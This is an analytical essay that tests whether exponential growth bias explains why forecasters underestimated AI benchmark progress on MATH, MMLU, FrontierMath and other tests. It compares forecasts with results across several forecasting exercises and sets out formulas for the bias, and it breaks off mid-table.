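# Does Exponential Growth Bias Explain Why Forecasters Underestimated AI Benchmark Progress?

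## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best AI system to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions, by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best system solved 50.3%.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had commissioned the forecasts himself, and other groups have since made predictions about AI test scores that were also too low. A popular explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage because people partly or wholly ignore compounding. On this account, forecasters guess too low because they expect AI to improve about as much next year as it did last year, when each year's gain is larger than the one before. Much about AI does compound, but a low forecast can have other causes,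 and it is not obvious that the bias applies to a score that cannot rise above 100%.

### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

The idea predates the forecasts it is now used to explain. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of technology with a "historical exponential view" and argued that most long-range forecasts are too low because forecasters take the linear view. They do so, he argued, because people judge the pace of change by their recent experience, and "an exponential curve approximates a straight line when viewed for a brief duration."

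Kurzweil's only evidence about forecasters is an exchange on a panel. A Nobel laureate had said that self-replicating nano-engineered entities were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was about right at the current rate of progress, but that the rate doubles every decade, so the work would take 25 calendar years. He also plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. These data are evidence that hardware improved exponentially and at an increasing rate, but they don't include forecasts, so they can't be used to test whether anyone had expected linear growth.

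Kurzweil's version fits the MATH case less well than people who cite the general idea tend to assume. He thought people overestimate progress in the short term, because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate it only in the long term, when exponential growth has the larger effect. The MATH forecast covered less than a year, so by his reasoning it should have been too high or about right.

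Later writers mostly repeat the claim with a new analogy. Suleyman (2026) writes in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* that "We evolved for a linear world", in which a two-hour walk covers twice the distance of a one-hour walk. As evidence, Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, cites the growth since 2010 in the computation used to train the largest models, from about 10¹⁴ operations to more than 10²⁶. (He calls this quantity training data, but operations measure computation.) Again, these figures don't measure how well people predict that growth. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser makes the same claim in the title of a September 2025 essay on his own site, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, and compares the discussion of AI with the first weeks of Covid-19.

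*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a Substack essay, also makes the Covid comparison, which it credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill. A few hundred cases outside China looked harmless to anyone who ignored how fast they were doubling. The essay says, "Humans have a bias towards assuming that linear trends will continue," and gives solar power as a second example. Solar could be real evidence, since people made forecasts about the technology, but the essay doesn't identify the forecasts or who made them. It does concede that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for the virus.

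Academic papers also make this claim. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, cite the physicist Albert Bartlett's complaint that humanity cannot understand the exponential function, and add that people "tend to predict that change will follow a linear trajectory", but they do not test this. The closest they come to a forecasting record is a revised forecast on Metaculus, an online platform that pools many people's predictions. Between 2020 and April 2026, its median date for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 to 2032. The forecasters may have realised that progress compounds, but they could equally have accepted compounding all along and expected it to be slower, or changed their minds about how much a general system requires.

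*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) collects actual forecasts that missed, including the MATH forecast, and concludes that AI progress keeps surprising experts, but it doesn't attribute this to linear intuition. Advocates of that explanation mostly lack such a record of forecasts.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated progress on compute, the computation that goes into AI. This result is also awkward for the exponential growth bias explanation. Compute is the textbook case of compounding growth in AI, so one would expect linear intuition to lower compute forecasts first.

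### How forecasters state a prediction

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the percentage they solve. Two that come up often are MATH and MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score any system has credibly reached by a given date. Forecasts of AI progress usually concern this figure, so one strong system can determine the outcome, however poorly the others perform.

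Steinhardt asked forecasters for probability distributions rather than single numbers. Each forecaster divided a total probability of 100% among ranges of possible scores, such as under 10% or 10% to 20%. The median is the score that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. If the outcome lands at a forecaster's 95th percentile, the forecaster had allowed only a 5% chance of anything higher. *Language models surprised us*, a review of how well people foresaw recent AI progress, reports that in Steinhardt's own later forecasts, the 2023 result on MATH fell at his 41st percentile and the result on MMLU at his 66th. He had guessed slightly high on MATH and slightly low on MMLU, and neither outcome should have surprised him. The 2022 result of 50.3% was far above what the commissioned forecasters expected, among scores to which they had given almost no probability.

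Percentiles also give a test for bias. Over many questions, outcomes should fall evenly across an unbiased forecaster's percentiles, with as many in the bottom tenth as in the top tenth. The Metaculus tournament's forecasts passed this test when its reviewer pooled all the questions, but the reviewer found opposite errors on benchmarks and compute after separating them. A single underprediction, a forecast whose central estimate is below the outcome, is weak evidence of bias because half of a perfect forecaster's medians will be too low. Establishing bias requires repeated misses in the same direction on independent questions, and two benchmarks that the same new model tops in the same month are hardly independent.

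"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group of people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses it this way in scoring a survey. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills, the same respondents' median was 20 points too low. A theory of why people underpredict has to be consistent with both results.

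Forecasters fall into a few groups. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The term originally referred to particular people. When Steinhardt called Eli Lifland a superforecaster, Lifland replied that he was not one in the trademarked sense, though some now apply the term to anyone with a good general record. A domain expert is someone chosen for knowledge of the subject, here usually a machine-learning researcher, who may never have scored their own predictions. A forecasting crowd is a large group whose answers a platform combines into one. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that crowds are typically more accurate than the individuals in them. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored the forecasters he had hired, the Metaculus crowd, AI experts and superforecasters. The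 distinction matters because a universal bias in human intuition ought to show up in every group.

### Three kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, is steepest halfway up, and levels off at a ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an epidemic, in which the total number of cases climbs exponentially until most people have caught the disease, then rises more slowly because few are left to infect.

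The table starts all three at 5 and lets all three reach 10 after a year. The logistic column has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear (adds 5) | Exponential (doubles) | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 19 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 33 |
| 4 | 25 | 80 | 51 |
| 5 | 30 | 160 | 69 |
| 6 | 35 | 320 | 82 |
| 8 | 45 | 1,280 | 95 |

Someone with only the first two readings cannot tell which column the scores will follow. At year 2 the exponential and the logistic differ by only one point. By year 5 the exponential has passed 100, the maximum for a percentage score, and the logistic is more than twice as high as the straight line. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the early readings will therefore forecast far too low even if the benchmark's scores follow the logistic rather than the exponential.

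Doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives two rules of thumb. The first is that something growing by x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks, so at 6% a week it doubles about every twelve weeks. The second is that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. A trillion is 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, so Suleyman's trillionfold rise in computation is about forty doublings, or roughly one every five months since 2010.

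The best-known doubling time in AI is that of the time horizon. This is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plotted the time horizon of successive models. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains why the plot attracted so much attention. The plot's vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications and exponential growth appears as a straight line. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, with signs that it had shortened to as little as three among models released from 2024 onward.

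### Wrong shape, wrong rate

Suppose the time horizon was half an hour four months ago, is one hour today, and will keep doubling every four months. Ann forecasts it with a straight line. Because it grew by half an hour in the last four months, she adds half an hour for every four months to come. Ben knows it grows exponentially but thinks it doubles every seven months.

| Months ahead | Actual | Ann's straight line | Ben's 7-month doubling |
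|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 4 hours | 10.8 hours |

Ann has made a shape error, meaning that she assumed the wrong kind of curve. Ben has made a rate error, meaning that he assumed the right kind of curve but the wrong growth rate. Only Ann shows exponential growth bias in its plain form. At four months, Ann's forecast is 90 minutes and Ben's is 89, so those two numbers alone can't show which of them ignored compounding. Forecasts for several dates can, because Ann's figures rise by equal amounts and Ben's by equal ratios. Her shortfall also widens much faster, from a factor of 3 after one year to 16 after two, compared with 2.4 and 6 for his. Ann might improve if someone showed her the data on a logarithmic axis, whereas Ben has already seen that graph and needs newer data. People who compound only in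 part will fall between the two, and distinguishing them from Ben requires the formal measures that psychologists have developed.

Even people who argue that progress is exponential can easily get the rate wrong. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* gives the doubling time of AI task length as seven months, then rounds this to two doublings a year and arrives at a millionfold increase in a decade. A seven-month doubling time would give an increase of about 145,000-fold. Both calculations assume exponential growth, but a one-month difference in the doubling time changes the result by a factor of about seven.

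*Hurtling through 2026*, in which a forecaster scores predictions made that January, offers a possible case of the bias in practice. By early March, the forecast for the 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too conservative. Anyone who follows that measure closely has probably seen it on METR's logarithmic axis, so the error seems more likely to come from assuming too long a doubling time than from exponential growth bias, though the miss alone is not enough to establish this. The MATH forecast is harder to classify than its reputation suggests, because the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, while a straight line from 6.9% in 2021 through their own forecast of 12.7% for 2022 would have reached only about 34%.

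Four causes other than exponential growth bias would also produce low forecasts. First, benchmark scores may follow S-shaped curves, so forecasts based on the slow start would be too low for the steep middle. Second, new methods may raise scores suddenly. For example, OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, after four years in which models had improved only from 0% to 5%, according to Grey and Segerie. Third, forecasters may anchor on the current score or on a benchmark's reputation for difficulty and adjust too little. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what models could do. Fourth, forecasters may not know the scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute. This might be why, in a tournament in late 2022, machine-learning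 researchers did reasonably well on MATH and MMLU, in Steinhardt's judgement, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

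## What forecasters predicted for AI benchmarks and what happened

Since 2020, five exercises have produced benchmark forecasts that anyone can now check against the results. Most forecasts were too low, but some were too high, and the errors ranged from less than one point on FrontierMath to 38 points on MATH. The two exercises with the best-known misses shared two benchmarks, so they are not fully independent.

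### MATH and MMLU

Steinhardt ran his contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Entries opened in August 2021 and closed at the end of September. Forecasters predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question carried a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payouts for the later years. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

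Besides MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt chose Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, which tests whether it can classify small images that have been altered to fool it. The central forecasts for June 2022 were 12.7% on MATH, 57.1% on MMLU, 73.0% on the videos and 70.4% on the altered images. The best scores were 50.3% on MATH and about 68% on MMLU, both far out in the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. The video result exceeded its forecast by less, and the result on altered images was below its forecast. One of the four forecasts was therefore too high, although this contest is the standard example of underprediction.

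The size of the forecasters' error on MATH depends heavily on the date the question resolved. That day, a new result from Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Steinhardt had chosen a date one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Even so, Minerva's 2022 score was roughly what the same forecasters expected for 2025.

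A second group of forecasters did no better. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a team with a strong track record and a particular interest in AI. The team gave about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026, but it reached that level four years early.

The second year went better for some forecasters. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 further trained on mathematics, and GPT-4 itself held the MMLU record. The MATH result fell within the range of Hypermind's new forecasts, which closed in August 2022, but its MMLU forecast was again far off. In July 2022, Steinhardt had publicly called Hypermind's MMLU median of 72.5% too low, because he calculated that combining two existing advances would already give 74.2%. He ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself, followed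 by AI experts in a separate tournament, then superforecasters in that tournament, and Hypermind last.

*AI forecasting two years in*, the post with this ranking, is now a standard reference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites it for the claim that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence for an improvement is thin. Steinhardt had no formal forecasts from researchers in the first year, so he compared his own expectations and informal conversations from that year with later formal forecasts that had a small amount of money attached. The separate tournament had also asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to rank its participants using newer Metaculus forecasts for 2024 in place of results.

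That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. It included 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, participants revised their forecasts and debated them in teams over four stages. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of such discussion did not materially change either side's views. The tournament had few AI specialists, and its median forecasts on AI risk come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

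The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four concerned AI benchmarks or something close to them: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages), and the year in which an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened. Superforecasters gave the MATH outcome 9.3% and domain experts gave it 21.4%. The respective figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, and 2.3% and 8.6% for the Olympiad gold. Across the four questions, superforecasters averaged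 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

A figure such as 21.4% is most naturally read as the chance a group gave to a score at least as high as the one reached, since the chance of any exact score is close to zero. For the Olympiad, it is the chance of a gold by 2025. On this reading, an unbiased forecaster would average 50% over many questions. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY then means that the score was only slightly above the middle of what they expected, and their 25% on MMLU means that it fell at about their 75th percentile. Neither result is very surprising. The superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU is a bigger surprise, since an unbiased forecaster should see a result that far above expectations about one time in fourteen.

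The percentages also seem to be averages across a group's members, which can differ a lot from the typical member's forecast. On MATH, the median AI expert expected a top score of 80% in 2024 and put the 95th percentile at 95%. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the same record and resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. If the XPT used a similar score, the typical expert had given a score that high little more than a 5% chance. The average could still be 21.4% if some experts gave it a much higher chance. Alternatively, the XPT question may have resolved at a lower score.

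Unlike the 2021 contestants, these forecasters also had a warning that progress could be faster than expected. In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had not anticipated Minerva. They later raised it, and by October at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's results as a reason not to underestimate progress again. The final forecasts on MATH were still too low.

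### Trend algorithms and a larger set of benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the XPT's participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either algorithm over the 38 questions. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the one that extended the trend.

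Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with benchmarks, so this result does not show that forecasters would have predicted AI correctly if they had trusted the trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, such as the use of certain weapons, and a prediction of no change is nearly perfect on those. Others were about quantities that change slowly, so their trends continued. A forecaster who thinks hard about such questions and moves away from the default will usually lose a little accuracy each time. The no-change algorithm must have done badly on AI benchmarks, because it would have predicted that every score would stay at its 2022 level.

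Trend extrapolation isn't obviously right for benchmarks either, because the result depends on which scores the algorithm uses, and two or three scores give little basis for choosing. A straight line through the MATH scores of August 2021 and June 2022 reaches 100% by the middle of 2023, when the actual score was 69.6%. A line through data from before Minerva would have been nearly flat. If the algorithm's trend was a straight line, as simple extrapolations usually are, then it beat individual forecasters by doing what exponential growth bias supposedly makes them do.

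The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament covered far more benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned it in 2019, and Metaculus offered prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. The foundation's review used Metaculus's weighted combination of users' forecasts at the time each question closed. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias, but they were too low on benchmarks and too high on compute and the number of research papers, and the difference between these two groups was too large to be due to chance.

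The benchmark errors were consistent but small. Of the 32 resolved benchmark questions, 14 ended above the crowd's 80th percentile; an unbiased forecaster would expect six or seven. Most of these questions were about image recognition or language modelling, where scores were moving by a few points a year. The largest underestimate of a percentage score was about five points, on the image-labelling test PASCAL-Context, where the crowd expected 63.6% in February 2023 and the best system reached 68.9%. Among the biggest surprises on all topics, the reviewer found no case like Minerva, in which a paper published a day before the deadline overturned the forecast.

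Metaculus's accuracy in the tournament was unimpressive. The reviewer used a log score, which gives zero to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 70% of its forecasts scored above zero. Metaculus's own analysis of every AI question on the platform found that its users' combined forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines. The two findings are compatible, since the tournament's questions may have been harder.

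The reviewer also tested whether accuracy fell when a question closed further ahead of its resolution date. A forecaster with exponential growth bias should do worse on two-year forecasts than on six-month ones, because the shortfall widens over time, as Ann's did. The reviewer found no such decline, but the data could not rule one out. The estimated effect was about zero, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.002 to a gain of 0.002 in the log score for each extra day between closing and resolution. Over a year, 0.002 a day adds up to about 0.7, as large as the crowd's average score.

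Another difficulty is that the relationship between accuracy and horizon depends on whether one compares different questions or successive forecasts on the same question. niplav, a pseudonymous writer, found this in old predictions from Metaculus and another site. Forecasts on a given question generally get better as the date approaches, but people tend to forecast long-range questions surprisingly well compared with short-range ones, perhaps because the questions are about different kinds of things. Open Philanthropy's comparison was between different questions.

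Grouping the tournament's benchmark questions by date gives a more direct test, because many of the same benchmarks appear at each date. For questions due in June 2021, four to nine months after they closed to forecasts, the average result was at the 77th percentile of the crowd's forecasts. It was at the 65th percentile for questions due in January 2022, about a year ahead, and at the 47th for those due in February 2023, almost two years ahead. Leaving out an Atari game on which the record did not change raises the last two figures to 73 and 52, but the underestimate still shrinks at later dates, partly because the crowd's ranges were wider for those dates. As a share of the score, the average shortfall without the Atari game was between 1% and 2.5% at all three dates, with no steady increase.

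That pattern is the opposite of what we would expect from people who ignore compounding, but it is only weak evidence against the bias. Most of these benchmarks were mature and had little room left for improvement, and when scores rise by only a few points, a straight line and a curve give almost the same forecast.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

For 2025, the website AI Digest invited its newsletter readers and followers on X to take a survey, and 421 people did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of fast AI progress. The respondents differed a good deal from the earlier superforecasters. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

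The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. The best score when the survey opened was about 0.6. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. However, that result came from running one model on five of the seven problems, and the forecast would have been too low if another model had scored higher. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether systems can fix real bugs in Python software, the median forecast was 88% and the best system reached 80.9%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, respondents expected scores to rise from 35% to 62%, and they rose to 82%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, respondents expected 60% and the result was 72.6%.

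The FrontierMath forecast missed by less than a point, partly through luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous record was 2%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median from after it was about 10% too high, so the overall median fell between the two. Respondents had also relied on OpenAI's figure for o3, whereas Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, measured o3 at 18.7%.

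OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and have altered others since, so the 24.5% that respondents started from and the 72.6% used to resolve the question are scores on noticeably different tests. Epoch AI first reported the second score as 66.3% and later corrected it.

The most recent underestimate comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. The late 2025 survey covered LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best accuracy to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time and may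 get harder, but the question counts the best score, so the 2026 answer will be at least 33%.

The set had only 15 problems, so solving a few more was enough to look like four years of progress in a few weeks. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader who commented on the institute's post pointed out that the four best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and that they had solved three different problems between them. By this reader's count, GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI systems could already solve. The forecast was still too low, but a gap of three problems on one small test is weak evidence of how far experts misjudge AI in general.

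LEAP later asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which measures AI systems' predictions against those that superforecasters made in 2024. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from Good Judgment, the company that organises many superforecasters, gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the general public. The superforecasters therefore expected faster progress than the experts did. By 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading systems had probably drawn level, with no significant difference in accuracy, but the question required AI to be ahead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the baseline dates from July 2024 and comes from individuals who worked largely alone, with little chance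 to update or discuss their forecasts. None of the three medians is clearly wrong yet, though the experts and the public may have been too cautious.

The table collects the main benchmark forecasts. The Metaculus rows are examples from its 32 resolved benchmark questions.

| Exercise | Benchmark and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
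| | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| XPT, 2022 | MATH, 2024 | 9.3% chance (superforecasters), 21.4% (experts) | happened |
| | MMLU, 2024 | 7.2%, 25% | happened |
| | QuALITY | 20.1%, 43.5% | happened |
| | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3%, 8.6% | happened |
| Metaculus tournament | COCO (object detection), June 2021 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
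| | PASCAL-Context, February 2023 | 63.6% | 68.9% |
| | SQuAD 2.0 (reading), February 2023 | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| | WikiSQL (database queries), February 2023 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
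| LEAP, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |

### Whether the misses amount to a bias

The outcomes in this table are correlated, so counting rows overstates the evidence. MATH and MMLU appear in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT, and the 2023 records on both used GPT-4. A better general-purpose language model usually improves scores in mathematics, reading and factual knowledge together, so a forecaster who underestimates the next model will be too low on all three. Epoch AI observes that scores on its five benchmarks also tend to move together, perhaps because they reflect a single underlying capability. The 32 benchmark questions in the Metaculus tournament cover only 13 measures, several of them at two or three dates.

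The strength of the XPT evidence depends on how correlated the four outcomes were. Suppose they were independent and each probability is the chance of a result at least that good. An unbiased forecaster's four probabilities would then have a product as small as the superforecasters' about 0.8% of the time, which is good evidence of bias. For the experts the figure is about 13%, which isn't. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one surprise, with a probability of 9.7% based on the superforecasters' average. The true correlation lies between these extremes, so the XPT alone is moderate evidence of bias in the superforecasters and weak evidence of bias in the experts.

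Correlation between questions cannot explain all of the low forecasts, since the exercises span several years and kinds of task. The image benchmarks of 2021 have little to do with GPT-4, and Cybench scores rose well above the forecast in 2025, when respondents had good reason to expect fast progress. Together, the exercises point to a tendency to forecast too low. They covered several dozen questions, but the number of separate surprises is probably closer to half a dozen.

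The choice of benchmarks also makes upward surprises more likely. Researchers design new tests to be hard for current systems, and people who write forecasting questions prefer tests that are still interesting. A score of 2% or 7% can rise much further than it can fall. The Metaculus tournament included some old benchmarks near their limits, and on those the crowd overestimated progress. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.9% in June 2021 and still 90.9% in February 2023, when the crowd had expected 91.9%. WikiSQL stayed at 87.8%, while the crowd had expected 91.6%. Researchers may have lost interest in these tests rather than reached the limit of what was possible.

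Selection of this kind makes large upward surprises more common, but it doesn't by itself make a good forecaster's median too low, because forecasters can see how much room for improvement a benchmark has. A reader of Steinhardt's results argued that the forecasters should have taken this into account. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the original paper. A forecaster who considered that history would have given a jump on MATH far more than a negligible chance, even without knowing what would cause it. Selection has more effect on which forecasts people repeat. The MATH forecast is famous, but few people have heard that forecasters overestimated robustness on CIFAR-10.

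The state of the art is also the best result from many attempts, which people may find hard to forecast. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough on a benchmark this year, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65%, but a forecaster who thinks about a typical laboratory will expect no breakthrough. None of the five exercises tested whether forecasters reason this way. If they do, it would help explain why results on mature benchmarks such as COCO, where many groups compete, kept coming in slightly above the forecast. It would explain less of the error on MATH, because forecasters gave so little probability to any system reaching 50%.

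In Steinhardt's contest, Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, so some of them could not express as much uncertainty as they felt. Eli Lifland, who took part, later estimated that there was about a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety had no such limit and also gave a forecast that looks too low. The interface therefore partly explains the MMLU miss but explains very little of the MATH miss.

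Overconfidence can make an ordinary error look extraordinary. For COCO in June 2021, the middle half of the Metaculus crowd's distribution ran from 57.3 to 57.6. The best system scored 58.7, which was 1.3 points above the median but at the 97th percentile. If the middle half had been two points wide, that score would hardly have been a surprise. A test for bias that uses percentiles, as Open Philanthropy's does, will therefore exaggerate such misses. Overconfidence alone, however, should produce about as many misses in each direction, and on this tournament's benchmarks more results were above the forecasts than below them.

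The AI Digest respondents did much better in this respect. Their 80% intervals contained the result about 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable interval, and those who did were probably more careful than the rest. Still, their record makes it hard to argue that everyone who forecasts AI benchmarks is both overconfident and prone to guess too low.

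### Forecasts that were too high

People who expect fast progress have overestimated it often enough to matter. The SWE-bench Verified forecast of 88% was higher than the 87% of problems that at least one of the many models Epoch AI had tested could solve. An Epoch analyst wrote in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He later concluded that he had overreacted to o3.

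Earlier studies of Metaculus also don't support the idea that forecasters consistently underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected more progress than occurred. The foundation's reviewer also examined a smaller Metaculus tournament from late 2019 and early 2020, in which top forecasters and AI safety experts took part. Their forecasts on its 34 resolved questions showed no bias in either direction, though there were too few questions to analyse benchmarks separately from other topics.

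The 2025 survey allows a comparison between people who expect fast AI progress and people who don't. Epoch AI describes it as a way to track the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very rapidly. Respondents who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. They scored slightly worse on the five benchmarks, averaging −0.01 compared with 0.06 for those with later dates, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but if underprediction were universal, the higher forecasts should have been more accurate.

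## Exponential growth bias in experiments and in formulas

If 100 units grow by 10% in one year and 20% in the next, the total becomes 132. Of the 32 added units, 30 come from applying the two percentages to the original 100, and the other two come from 20% growth on the ten units added in the first year. Someone with exponential growth bias counts the 30 but leaves out some or all of the other two.

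This is close to the strict definition in Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, which counts only the failure to see how growth in one period multiplies growth in another. It excludes other mistakes, such as adding up a series of payments wrongly. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines the bias more loosely, as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively."

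Ignoring compounding makes little difference over two years but a large one over a working life. Savings that earn 7% a year grow about fifteenfold in forty years with compounding, but less than fourfold if growth is linear. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over forty years.

### Two formulas for the bias

The older formula comes from the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria, who published the founding experiment in 1975. If a quantity multiplies by a factor c in each period, it reaches c^t times its starting value after t periods. In their model, people respond as if it reached m × c^(βt), where β is the share of the exponent that people take into account and m is a general tendency to give large or small answers.

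Stango and Zinman brought this model into economics. Its usual form there sets m to 1 and writes β as 1 − θ, so that perceived growth at a rate i over t periods is

(1 + i)^((1 − θ)t)

A person who estimates growth accurately has a θ of 0. Someone with a θ of 0.5 expects only as much growth in ten periods as occurs in five.

Levy and Tasoff use a different formula. For a constant growth rate, the perceived value of one unit after t periods is

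(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α)it

In this formula, an α of 1 gives accurate compound growth, and an α of 0 gives simple interest, 1 + i·t. For values in between, Levy and Tasoff suggest imagining that a fraction α of the interest stays in the account and compounds, while the saver puts the rest under the mattress.

The table applies both formulas to a quantity that doubles in each period. The median α in Levy and Tasoff's sample of the US population was 0.6.

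| Periods | Actual | Partly biased (α = 0.6) | Fully linear (α = 0) | Stango and Zinman (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
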